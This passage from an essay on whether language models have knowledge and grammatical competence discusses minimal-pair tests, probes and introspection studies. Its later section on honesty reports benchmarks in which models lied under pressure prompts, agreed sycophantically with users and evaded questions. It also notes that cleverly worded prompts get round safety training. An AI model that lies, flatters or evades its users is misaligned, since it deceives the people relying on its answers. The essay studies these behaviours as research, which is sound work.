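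A user's pretence can't establish what the model lacks. If a child pretends that the family dog is a wolf, the dog's beliefs don't change. Mallory largely accepts this, and separates what a chatbot's words mean from what its network represents. A parrot's brain may represent all sorts of things even though its speech means nothing. Someone could therefore be a fictionalist about chatbots' words and still accept the evidence that models represent facts internally.

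### Knowledge that does not guide behaviour

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) accepts that chatbots have knowledge in roughly the sense that books do, but argues that this knowledge never guides what chatbots do in conversation.

The clearest example is chess, where a chatbot can recite all the rules, including some that amateurs forget, and play fairly well, then suddenly make an illegal move. Broersen thinks this happens because the chatbot learned to state the rules from texts about chess and to play from records of games, and nothing connects the two. In the terms used for Quine's grammars, the rules it states fit most of its moves but do not guide them.

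Broersen argues that knowledge guides behaviour only if different knowledge would have led to different behaviour, and that next-token prediction provides no mechanism for this. A model trained on texts that state the rules of chess wrongly but record only legal games would recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones, without detecting any conflict. Broersen infers that when an ordinary chatbot plays by the rules it states, it does so only because the people who wrote its training texts did. More training would improve the match between the stated rules and the play without making the play depend on the stated rules.

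The thought experiment suggests that a model could be disconnected in this way, but not that ordinary training never creates a connection. People can also end up like the imagined model. Many schoolchildren have learned that a sentence must not end with a preposition, and they go on ending sentences with prepositions in good English. Their stated rule doesn't guide their speech, but this is hardly a reason to deny that they know English, since it is what we would expect if their speech depends on implicit knowledge.

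The illegal moves could also come from losing track of the board rather than not knowing the rules. A chatbot that plays chess through text is like someone playing blindfold, who may forget where a piece is but still know how it moves. *Deflating Deflationism* discusses a similar case, in which models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". They received the word as a few tokens and had no direct access to its letters, so the mistake was poor evidence that they couldn't count.

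Broersen considers the objection that people, too, fail to act on what they know. Broersen replies that a person who is shown the contradiction will explain it and then change either the behaviour or the opinion, whereas a chatbot apologises because it was trained to and may then repeat the mistake. But everything written in a conversation is part of the input for the next prediction, so a rule that a model writes out before making a move can influence that move. Broersen concedes in a footnote that instructions in a prompt allow stated knowledge to affect behaviour, though only because the model has learned to follow instructions.

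An investigator could test the claim by inventing a version of chess in which bishops may not cross the middle of the board, explaining it to a model and playing a game with it. The model would have no records of such games to imitate. If it followed the new rule, and changed its play when the investigator changed the rule, the stated rule would be guiding its moves.

### Paul's separate kind of knowledge

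Perhaps models have a different kind of knowledge from ours. In *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, a lecture to neuroscientists, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2024) suggested that we can think of a language model as realizing a certain type of mind, with a certain type of knowledge. On this approach, we also need to explain how people can infer that a model has such knowledge and how it relates to ordinary human knowledge.

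Separate terms would clear up some of the confusion. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared standard philosophical definitions of knowledge with AI researchers' use of the word, and found inconsistencies and gaps. Someone who says that models lack human knowledge may not be disagreeing with someone who says that they have knowledge of some kind. But Shanahan already accepts that a model contains knowledge as an encyclopaedia does, and Broersen accepts something similar. If Paul's kind of knowledge amounts to no more than this, it is just a new name for what the sceptics already accept.

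*Deflating Deflationism* faces the same difficulty because it uses "belief" in an undemanding sense. It acknowledges that attributing beliefs to models would be trivial if we simply defined belief in a way that models satisfy. Its solution is to define "F-belief", named after Fodor, as a state that meets the representationalist definition of belief. The paper claims that F-belief is a real mental state, simpler than ours, and that its definition is not arbitrary, but does not insist that it fully accounts for human belief.

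That seems the right kind of answer, because it makes the claim depend on what happens inside the model. A separate kind of knowledge would have to meet a similar standard. It should exclude encyclopaedias and Block's machine, and saying that a model has it should help us predict what the model will do in cases we haven't tried. If it does neither, both sides can agree that models have it and still disagree about whether it is really knowledge.

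### Which kinds of understanding the sceptics deny

The sceptics also differ over understanding. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns how expressions are related to each other, from referential semantics, which concerns how they are related to the world. Knowing that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle belongs to the first, and knowing which things are cars belongs to the second. Søgaard finds five positions in the literature:

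- Models have only syntax, meaning patterns in the order of words.
- Models have inferential semantics but not referential semantics.
- Models have both, and their words refer because their internal representations are organized in the same way as the things represented.
- Models have both, and their words refer because training connects them to a community of speakers.
- Models have inferential semantics, but only chatbots trained on human feedback can acquire referential semantics.

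Søgaard defends a sixth position, that models have both kinds of semantics and that internal organization and outside connections both contribute to reference. Part of the evidence is that researchers can align the word vectors for two languages well enough to extract a bilingual dictionary, without giving the program any translated examples. This would be surprising if the vectors recorded only patterns of usage particular to each language. Søgaard claims only that the result supports "weak" reference, a match with other representations of the world.

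Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots can refer by imagining a base model already so good at conversation that further training changes nothing. The resulting chatbot would have the same weights as the base model, yet on this view only the chatbot would understand language.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye are closest to the syntax-only position, denying even that a model's "and" means *and*. The pattern of inferences that governs the word also describes an electrical circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on, so following the pattern is not enough to give the word its meaning. Mallory denies that a chatbot's words have either kind of meaning but leaves open whether its internal states have content, so evidence from word vectors does not count against fictionalism.

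Shanahan says he takes no position on meaning. His doubts are about a model's contact with the world, so he is most sceptical that models have anything like an understanding of what their words refer to. He finds it harder to say whether models reason, because a logically valid inference is valid whatever its words refer to.

Broersen's objection doesn't match any of the five positions. A chatbot could connect the word "bishop" with other words and with real bishops on real boards, and still move a bishop illegally just after explaining how it moves. Broersen denies that either kind of understanding guides what the chatbot does. Researchers have also looked for this gap between understanding and action by testing whether models can apply the concepts they define.

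## Grammatical knowledge in a model's probabilities and in its answers

Broersen's chatbot recites the rules of chess and then makes an illegal move. People do the reverse with grammar, following rules they cannot recite. A language model might likewise write good English but answer questions about it poorly. Researchers have tested both models' writing and their answers, and disagree about which is better evidence of what a model knows.

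### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in a single grammatical respect. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" paired with a copy that has "is" in place of "are". An investigator credits a model with the rule, here subject-verb agreement, if the model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher string probability.

Here is how the comparison works, with invented numbers. Both sentences start with the same five words, so the model gives both beginnings the same probability, say $10^{-9}$. It then gives "are" a probability of 0.06 and "is" a probability of 0.02. After either verb, it gives "on the table" a probability of 0.001. The string probabilities are

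$$P(\text{… are on the table}) = 10^{-9} \times 0.06 \times 0.001 = 6 \times 10^{-14}$$

$$P(\text{… is on the table}) = 10^{-9} \times 0.02 \times 0.001 = 2 \times 10^{-14}$$

Both probabilities are tiny because any particular sentence is unlikely, but the first is three times the second, so the model passes. The test includes no questions, and the model could pass it even if the word "verb" had never appeared in its training data.

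Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, explain why this pair is a good test. The singular noun "cabinet" is next to the verb, so a program that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". A program that only counted short runs of words would need runs of at least five to find "keys" and "are" together. The two sentences are also equally plausible, since both put the keys in the same place. An investigator can allow for any difference in how common "is" and "are" are by adding two sentences about "the key to the cabinets". GPT-2, a small model from 2019, favoured the right verb in nearly all sentences of this kind. People produce the right one about 85 per cent of the time.

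The best-known collection of minimal pairs, BLiMP, contains about 67,000 English pairs, and researchers have made others for more than a hundred languages. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) identifies the labels as the method's weak point. Researchers usually generate the pairs from templates, and native speakers don't always perceive the intended contrast. If a language model checks the pairs, the checker is the same sort of system as the models being tested.

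The method suits grammar better than facts. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out that the most probable answer to a question may be wrong, because a model may divide the probability of the right answer among several ways of writing it, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". The two sentences in a good minimal pair differ only in the feature being tested.

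### Asking a model about grammar

An alternative is to ask the model which sentence is better, or whether a given sentence is grammatical. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this method with measuring the model's probabilities directly. They noted that one could have a model continue "The keys to the cabinet", or give it those words and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that understood the question and could report its own predictions perfectly would give "are" the same probability in both cases, and likewise for "is".

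Hu and Levy tested six models, three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Newer models have long since surpassed all six. For grammar, they used 735 minimal pairs, 390 from BLiMP and 345 from another collection, SyntaxGym. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences in a pair, and also asked the models questions in three wordings, such as "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" Two further experiments concerned which words were likely to come next.

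The probabilities nearly always gave the better score, and the few exceptions came in the experiments on likely words rather than grammar. Models that did better than chance when asked about one sentence at a time improved when they saw both sentences together. The answers matched the probabilities less well as the task and the wording moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar does not prove that the model lacks the rule. They suggested that if we distinguish competence from performance in language models, string probabilities are the natural place to look for competence, and answers to prompts count as performance.

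This matters for a dispute that began the same year, when Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three language models to judge sentences and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes". In 2024 Jennifer Hu, Kyle Mahowald and others tested models on the same constructions by comparing probabilities, and found that the results agreed with people's judgements. Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied that Hu's group had overestimated the models by holding them to a different standard from people, who have to answer the question.

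If models are biased towards "yes", both sides could be right about their own results. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked about a grammatical sentence and 0.7 when asked about an ungrammatical one. It will usually call both grammatical, so its answers will look worthless as judgements. But comparing the two probabilities shows that it is more inclined to say "yes" to the grammatical sentence.

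In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) tested 19 open models on 1,444 minimal pairs and found a similar position bias. They labelled the two sentences in each pair A and B, asked which one followed the norms of standard Ukrainian, then swapped the sentences and asked again. Ten of the models named the same letter both times on more than 95 per cent of the pairs. Further training to follow instructions affected consistency more than model size did. Every base model chose the same sentence both times on fewer than a fifth of the pairs, while one chat model with only four billion parameters did so on two thirds.

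One base model chose the same sentence in both orders on only 19 per cent of pairs, but when Babarytskyi and colleagues averaged the strength of its preference over the two orders, it favoured the correct sentence 85 per cent of the time. They regard the high score as an artefact of the averaging that only looks like competence. That seems too harsh. A preference for the letter A helps the correct sentence in one order and hurts it by about as much in the other, so averaging should cancel it, and a model that responded only to position would score near 50 per cent. More likely, this model has a disposition to pick the correct sentence, but a much stronger disposition to pick one letter hides it in the model's answers.

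A serious disadvantage of comparing probabilities is that outsiders can do it only where the developer makes the numbers available. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped supplying arbitrary word probabilities for one of its models. Babarytskyi and colleagues could test only open models, none with more than twelve billion parameters, so we can't tell from their results how the leading chat models would do.

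### Likelihood and grammaticality

Leivada, Dentella and Günther also objected that people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. They argued that if string probability reveals what a model knows about grammar, grammatical sentences should score above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it.

No probability threshold separates grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$, 64 times less, because the second uses rarer words. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) add in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that even a perfect model couldn't have such a threshold. A language model gives every string some probability, and grammatical sentences have no maximum length,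 so infinitely many of them must be less probable than any given ungrammatical string.

They explain why pairs can still work. In their account, a writer starts with a message $m$ and usually expresses it grammatically ($g = 1$), but sometimes makes an error ($g = 0$). The probability of a string $s$ adds up all the ways in which it could have come about:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

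If errors are rare, a grammatical sentence is about as probable as its message. An ungrammatical sentence $s'$ that differs from it by one error is less probable by a factor that depends on the chance of an error, $\varepsilon$, and on a quantity $A$. This quantity allows for the other errors the writer could have made and for other messages that might have gone wrong in the same way:

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m)$$

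$$\log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \varepsilon + \log A$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the message, and the remaining difference depends on the error. Without a matched pair, differences in message can easily affect probability more than differences in grammar. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

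Hu and colleagues tested the account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and pairs that people judged to differ more in acceptability also tended to differ more in probability. When they pooled the English sentences, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75 per cent of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Within pairs, the grammatical sentence scored higher about 80 per cent of the time, so pairing helps, but less than the theory might lead one to expect.

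This explains why the threshold fails, but it doesn't show that models have what Leivada and her co-authors found missing. People can tell that Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, although it is nonsense that hardly anyone would have written before he did. They don't seem to need an ungrammatical version for comparison. If a model makes the same distinction, the distinction must appear somewhere other than in the size of the string's probability.

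The linguist Roni Katzir thinks that language models do not distinguish correctness from probability at all. In his lecture *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation* (2026), he contrasts "The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded", which is correct but improbable, with a sentence beginning "The key to the cabinets were missing", which is wrong but probable, since people often make that slip. Katzir holds that this distinction is fundamental to human thought, in morals and science as well as in language, and that language models output only probabilities. He had written in 2023 that the distinction was "entirely foreign" to them.

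The Ukrainian study seems at first to support his view. Ukrainian has a special form of a name for addressing someone, the vocative, so a person calling Oleh should say "Olezhe". The sixteen models that had no special training in Ukrainian gave the vocative the higher probability in only 8 per cent of pairs, far below the 50 per cent that guessing would produce. Across all 19 models, accuracy on subject–verb agreement was 95 per cent. The models also did badly on some phrases that imitate Russian. For "to raise an issue", they gave the imitation a higher probability than the standard Ukrainian phrase in 84 per cent of cases.

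In the second case, though, it is unclear whether the models have failed to learn any grammar. Babarytskyi and colleagues took their standard from handbooks of good usage and observe that models do worst on the phrases Ukrainians actually use. Competence in Chomsky's sense is a speaker's knowledge of the language they speak, which may differ from the language the handbooks recommend. A model that prefers the common phrase has arguably learned Ukrainian as people write it.

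The vocative result raises a different problem because vocative forms are slightly longer, and multiplying more probabilities together tends to give a smaller product. One model with extra training in Ukrainian preferred the vocative in 56 per cent of pairs by total probability, but in 95 per cent when the investigators allowed for length by averaging over the tokens. An investigator has to choose how to compute probability, even though Hu and Levy call it a "direct" measurement, and in this case whether the model appears to know the rule depends on that choice.

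A more direct reply to Katzir uses the models' internal activity. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and spoiled a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a probe to tell the originals from the copies using a model's internal activity. On English sentences that linguists had classified as grammatical or ungrammatical, the probe did better than the model's probabilities. It did worse than the probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that it was not just detecting likelihood. Its scores correlated only weakly or moderately with probability, from about 0.09 to 0.47. A probe trained on English also worked to some extent in other languages, including Japanese and Chinese, though in Dutch the probabilities were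 better at picking the grammatical sentence in a pair.

In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 25 models. They found a single direction in the models' internal activity that separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences across many kinds of error. They also checked that other properties of the sentences, such as plausibility, did not fully explain the separation.

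These findings make "entirely foreign" hard to defend. Katzir could still reply that the probe draws the distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and that the model may not use it. A probe alone can't establish that the model uses the distinction, which is the condition Herrmann and Levinstein call "use".

### Whether a model's answers report its own probabilities

Linguists often ask speakers whether a sentence sounds right and assume the answer reflects the speaker's implicit knowledge. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether the same holds for language models. They used 21 open models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, and 1,048 minimal pairs. For each pair, they compared the probabilities each model gave the two sentences and asked the model about them in eight wordings.

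All the models did better than chance by both methods, but the two methods agreed poorly about which pairs were hard. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely, averaged about 0.25. Suppose each method gets 10 pairs in 100 wrong. With a kappa of 0.25, the two methods would share about three errors, compared with about one if their errors were unrelated and all ten if the answers matched the probabilities perfectly.

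Song and colleagues then tested for introspection in a stricter sense. A model's answers might match its probabilities just because both are mostly right, or because similar models have similar preferences. So the researchers compared how well a model's answers predicted its own probabilities and those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. The answers were no better at predicting the model's own probabilities. The researchers also found no sign that a model had special access to its own predictions in the simpler task of saying which of two words was more likely to come next.

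Song and colleagues' method can be used to check whether a model's agreement with a rule comes "from the inside", as Thomas Nagel required of speakers. The results for the models they tested are discouraging. Each model's answers about sentences were informative, but they were no better as evidence about that model than about a closely related one.

The study also makes it harder to locate a model's competence in its probabilities. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when Song and colleagues compared probabilities, as Hu and Levy would expect, but larger ones did better when asked. One of the Ukrainian models also did better when asked. It gave the correct sentence the higher probability in 89 per cent of pairs and chose it in 99 per cent when asked, although its choice often changed with the order of the sentences. On the vocative it scored only 58 per cent by probability,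 but it made so few mistakes overall when asked that it must have got more than nine vocatives in ten right.

If a model's answers were only a distorted expression of the knowledge in its probabilities, they shouldn't be more accurate than the probabilities. Large models presumably have a second source of information, perhaps the grammar books and language forums in their training text. They would then resemble schoolchildren who can state the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition but still break it. Such children know one rule explicitly and another implicitly, and it would be a mistake to ask which is their real competence.

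### Whether a model can make a slip

Katzir denies that the distinction between competence and performance applies to models. People who get lost in a sentence full of nested clauses can work it out with more time and a pencil. He wrote in 2023 that models' failures can't be excused this way, and that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy take his reasoning to be that a model's next-word probabilities follow from its design, its weights and the preceding text. The model computes them in full every time, so "further time and resources are of no use". In the 2026 lecture, Katzir still attributes models' errors to their competence.

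Millière and Rathkopf (2024) defend the distinction between competence and performance in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. To avoid assuming that models know anything, they define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard in a given experiment. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or badly despite having it because of anxiety. They complain that researchers readily discount a model's successes as cheating but rarely consider whether something interfered with its competence when it fails.

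They describe three kinds of interference. The first is an extra task demand, such as having to give an explicit verdict on a sentence when the investigator wants to know only whether the model keeps track of grammar. The second is a limit on how much computation the model can do before it answers. The third is a competing process inside the model, such as the memorised answers that for a while interfered with the general method in the network that learned modular addition.

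The second kind directly answers Katzir's point about time. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can go over a problem internally a varying number of times before it chooses a word. The test sentence was about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", though its weights and the sentence had not changed. Many current models also do better on hard problems when they can write out their reasoning first, so more time and resources evidently help to some extent.

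That example concerns common sense, so it doesn't show that any particular grammatical error was a slip. A closer case involves sentences with one clause nested inside another. Researchers had found that people were better than models at choosing the right verb in these sentences. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, practice and feedback. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, including on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

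Millière and Rathkopf set two requirements to keep defenders from blaming every failure on performance. The supposed obstacle must make performance worse, and coping with it must not be part of the ability in question. An investigator can check the first by removing the obstacle, as Lampinen did. The second is more open to dispute. Leivada and her co-authors could say that the ability to judge sentences is part of knowing a language, since such judgements are linguists' main evidence about people. But small children speak grammatically before they can say whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues also imagine a model trained on text that never contains the word "grammatical". It would write just as well as a model that had seen the word, but it would be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

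### From a preference to a rule

A model's probability for a word is how often it would produce that word if it chose at random according to its own predictions. An investigator without access to the probabilities could estimate them by having the model continue "The keys to the cabinet" ten thousand times and counting how often it wrote "are" and "is". So the string probabilities that Song and colleagues treat as the truth about a model's linguistic knowledge are facts about its behaviour, or more exactly its dispositions, even though they look internal. A representationalist will want to know what produces them.

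A model's probabilities are also an odd place to look for competence in Chomsky's sense. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model learns from text that includes people's mistakes, so its probabilities reflect what people tend to write. A linguist would call that performance rather than competence. Writing and answering questions seem better described as two kinds of performance, each of which is evidence about whatever underlies it. Writing is usually the better evidence of implicit knowledge, because implicit knowledge is knowledge that shows in use.

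A model that prefers "are" may not be following the rule that a verb agrees with its subject, because its preference equally fits the rule that a verb agrees with the first noun in the sentence. An investigator can separate these two rules with another pair, such as "Behind the keys the cabinet is locked" and "Behind the keys the cabinet are locked", but there will always be further rules that fit all the pairs tried so far. This is a practical concern, because Futrell and Mahowald report that a program that only counts short runs of words does fairly well on parts of BLiMP. They recommend controlling a model's training data and then testing the model on sentences unlike any in that data.

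Better pairs can eliminate any rule that makes a wrong prediction somewhere, but they can't decide between rules that permit exactly the same sentences, as Quine's two grammars do. An investigator has to intervene on the mechanism to decide between those. Millière (2024) argues in *Language Models as Models of Language* that such interventions, combined with control over a model's training data, could help test theories of linguistic competence. Li and Kim cite studies of this kind in which a small number of units in a model were responsible for its preference for grammatical sentences, and note that researchers have also examined whether the units that handle agreement in one language do so in others.

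If the same few units produce the right verb in sentences that share little except their grammar, those units are a good candidate for what Davies called a causal common factor. Something in the model would then guide its choice of verb, though not necessarily the rule that linguists write down. Millière and Rathkopf would add that using a different rule is no reason to deny the model competence, so long as its method works on new sentences.

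## Honesty, willingness to answer and other factors that hide knowledge

String probabilities work well for studying a model's grammar but less well for studying which facts it knows. Investigators usually have to ask the model about facts, and it may give a wrong answer, or none, even when it knows the right one.

The chat model that agreed with its user about Sydney may have had a masked disposition to answer "Canberra". But a model that had never come across Canberra might also say "Sydney", so the claim is worth making only if we can say how to remove the mask and what we would then expect the model to do.

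### What trying means for a model

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, make such claims testable. They adapt an analysis of human ability that goes back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore, according to which a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. In their version, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried.

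They illustrate the idea with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes when the light is bad or something distracts him, but he still has the ability. For a language model, the relevant conditions include the wording of the prompt, any instructions the developer adds and the procedure for choosing words from the model's probabilities. The model has the capability if, under some set of these conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

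A model is "trying" to do something, in the sense used here, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing it. This does not imply a will or an effort. Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is trying to add, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model that the user had first told to always output 57 would also answer 57, but its answer would stay the same when the numbers changed. A model can also try and fail, since the test doesn't require the answer to be right.

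Wrong answers need more care, because a model may give them as part of a role. A model playing a schoolchild who is bad at geography might name Sydney for Australia and Toronto for Canada. Its answers would change with the country but not with the wording of the question, so they would look like failed attempts to name the capital. The investigator therefore also has to delete the instruction to play a schoolchild, leaving the question unchanged. If the model then answers "Canberra" and "Ottawa", its earlier answers were aimed at being plausibly wrong. This check isn't available if the tendency comes from training, because there is no instruction to delete. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour may not settle which explanation is best, and that investigators may have to look inside the model.

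To evaluate a capability, they would discard every output that was not an attempt and measure how often the rest succeeded. An investigator who likes the model may discard its failures too. To reduce this risk, they have the investigator decide in advance what counts as an attempt. They also advise caution about a model that attempts only a few questions. Three right answers out of three attempts mean little if the model did not attempt the other ninety-seven questions.

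Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction to explain why a chat model produces hate speech far less often after developers train it on people's preferences between answers. They argue that the model can still produce hate speech but has become much less likely to try. Their reasons are that the training changes the model relatively little, that a small amount of further training undoes it, and that cleverly worded prompts get round it. A filter that blocks offensive text after the model has written it is an even clearer case of masking. The model and a perfect filter together cannot produce hate speech, but the model keeps its general ability to do so.

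A difficult case is a model trained so successfully not to attempt a task that no prompt could make it try. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can do the task. Philosophers discuss a similar case, a dancer who would dance well if she tried, but who gets so nervous when she tries that she only flails. Harding and Sharadin suggest that they could, if necessary, require that some action by which the model would succeed be practically available to it, meaning that the model is reasonably likely to perform that action. Under this requirement, the perfectly trained model would probably not count as having the ability.

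That may be right about ability, but it seems wrong about knowledge. A monk who could never bring himself to break a vow of silence can still know the capital of Australia. Similarly, a model might use the fact to plan a route to parliament even if nothing could get it to name the capital. So even a good account of when a model can answer a question is not quite an account of what it knows.

### Three explanations of the same score

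Suppose that a model answers 60 per cent of a set of questions correctly. Let $k$ be the proportion of the answers it knows, $w$ the proportion of the questions it is willing to answer, and $h$ the proportion of its answers in which it is honest. If these are independent of each other, and we ignore lucky guesses, then

$$\text{correct} = k \times w \times h$$

$$\text{refused} = 1 - w$$

$$\text{false} = w\,(1 - k \times h)$$

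Three very different models could get the same score. All the numbers here are invented:

| Model | $k$ | $w$ | $h$ | Correct | Refused | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Reticent | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Lying | 0.75 | 1 | 0.80 | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Someone who looks only at correct answers would conclude that the reticent, ignorant and lying models know equally much. Counting refusals is enough to identify the reticent model. But the ignorant and lying models produce the same proportions of correct answers, refusals and false answers, so asking more questions of the same kind would not help distinguish them.

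To distinguish the lying model from the ignorant one, the investigator has to change the incentive to lie. If she removes it completely, the lying model's score rises to 75 per cent and the ignorant model's stays at 60. If she removes only half of the dishonesty, so that $h$ rises to 0.90, the lying model's score rises to 67.5 per cent. An increase suggests that the model knew more than its first score indicated, but the new score is a lower limit on what it knows. If the score doesn't change, the model may not have been hiding any knowledge, or the investigator may have removed the wrong incentive.

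Stich's clause about being inclined to be truthful in effect sets $h$ to 1. In practice, investigators have to estimate honesty and willingness from behaviour, which is the aim of much recent research.

### Honesty under pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to separate honesty from accuracy. They say that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, so a model can seem to become more honest when it has only learned more facts. They collected 1,500 examples, each about a known fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4 per cent).

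One way to test a model's honesty is to compare what it says about a statement with and without pressure to lie. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by asking for a press statement in which the truth would be inconvenient. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure prompt. Some ask the model to confirm a falsehood it has already told, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or make up statistics. In others, an operator privately gives the model a fact and encourages it to tell the user something different.

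To find out what a model believes, Ren and colleagues ask it about a statement three times in neutral terms. For true-or-false statements, they add two indirect questions. If all the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief. If not, they record that the model has no belief, and whatever it says under pressure doesn't count as a lie. A second language model reads the responses and identifies the position the first model takes in each one. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time.

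Most of the 30 models tested lied often. Grok 2 contradicted its stated belief in 63 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Yet the more capable models answered more than 70 per cent of the neutral questions correctly. Someone who saw only the answers given under pressure would have badly underestimated how often these models could answer correctly without it.

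The researchers also found that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. Across 27 models, computing power had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. At least among the models of early 2025, a larger model's answers under pressure could be a worse guide to what it knew than a smaller model's.

Newer models do much better on this test. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives honesty rates of 95.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. On Ren and colleagues' scoring, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate would have been 73.4 per cent. But their honesty score is the proportion of examples in which the model does not lie, meaning that it does not state the opposite of what it says in neutral conditions. A model that evaded every question would therefore score 100 per cent without revealing what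 it knows.

The false statements may not have been lies. Ren and colleagues define lying as saying something one does not believe so that someone else will believe it. They wrote the intention to mislead into the situations but did not check whether the model had it. A model that drafts a misleading press statement may be writing on someone else's behalf, as a speechwriter does, without itself trying to make anyone believe the statement. This matters for judging the model's character, but much less for finding out what it knows. Either way, the press statement is poor evidence of what the model would say if someone asked it directly.

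When a model agrees with its user, it can be hard to tell whether its belief has changed. Ren and colleagues cite 2022 work by Ethan Perez and others in which models changed their answers to appeal to different audiences. A model that says "Sydney" after its user has said so may just be going along with the user, which masks its disposition to say "Canberra". It may instead have taken the remark as evidence and changed its mind, in which case the disposition is gone, at least for that conversation. Ren and colleagues tried to separate these cases by excluding prompts that offered new evidence, since these might change what the model believes.

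Suppose a model agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. To help tell whether the user persuaded it or it was only being agreeable, we can stay in the same conversation and ask for something in which agreement brings no reward, such as directions for a friend who wants to watch the Australian parliament. If the model sends the friend to Canberra, it was probably only being agreeable. Asking again in a fresh conversation can't distinguish the two, because the user's remark is no longer there to influence the answer.

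### Refusals and guesses

A model that declines to answer may not know the answer, or it may know and be cautious. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. Their accuracy was almost the same, with the older model, o4-mini, answering 24 per cent correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22 per cent. But o4-mini answered 75 per cent incorrectly and declined 1 per cent, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26 per cent incorrectly and declined 52 per cent.

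If we ignore lies and lucky guesses, o4-mini knew 24 or 25 per cent of the answers. The other model knew at least 22 per cent, and as many as 74 per cent if it knew the answer to every question it declined. That is very unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out. The older model, o4-mini, looks less reliable because it is willing to guess, but that willingness also makes its knowledge much easier to estimate.

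Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models guess so readily. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for saying "I don't know". Developers who want their models to do well on these tests therefore have a reason to train them to guess.

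Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July (or perhaps 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. The model's excessive willingness to answer hid its ignorance, and an investigator who asked only once might have mistaken the answer for a false belief.

They propose that each question should state how confident the model has to be before it answers. If the threshold is $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model whose chance of being right is $p$, answering beats declining when

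$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

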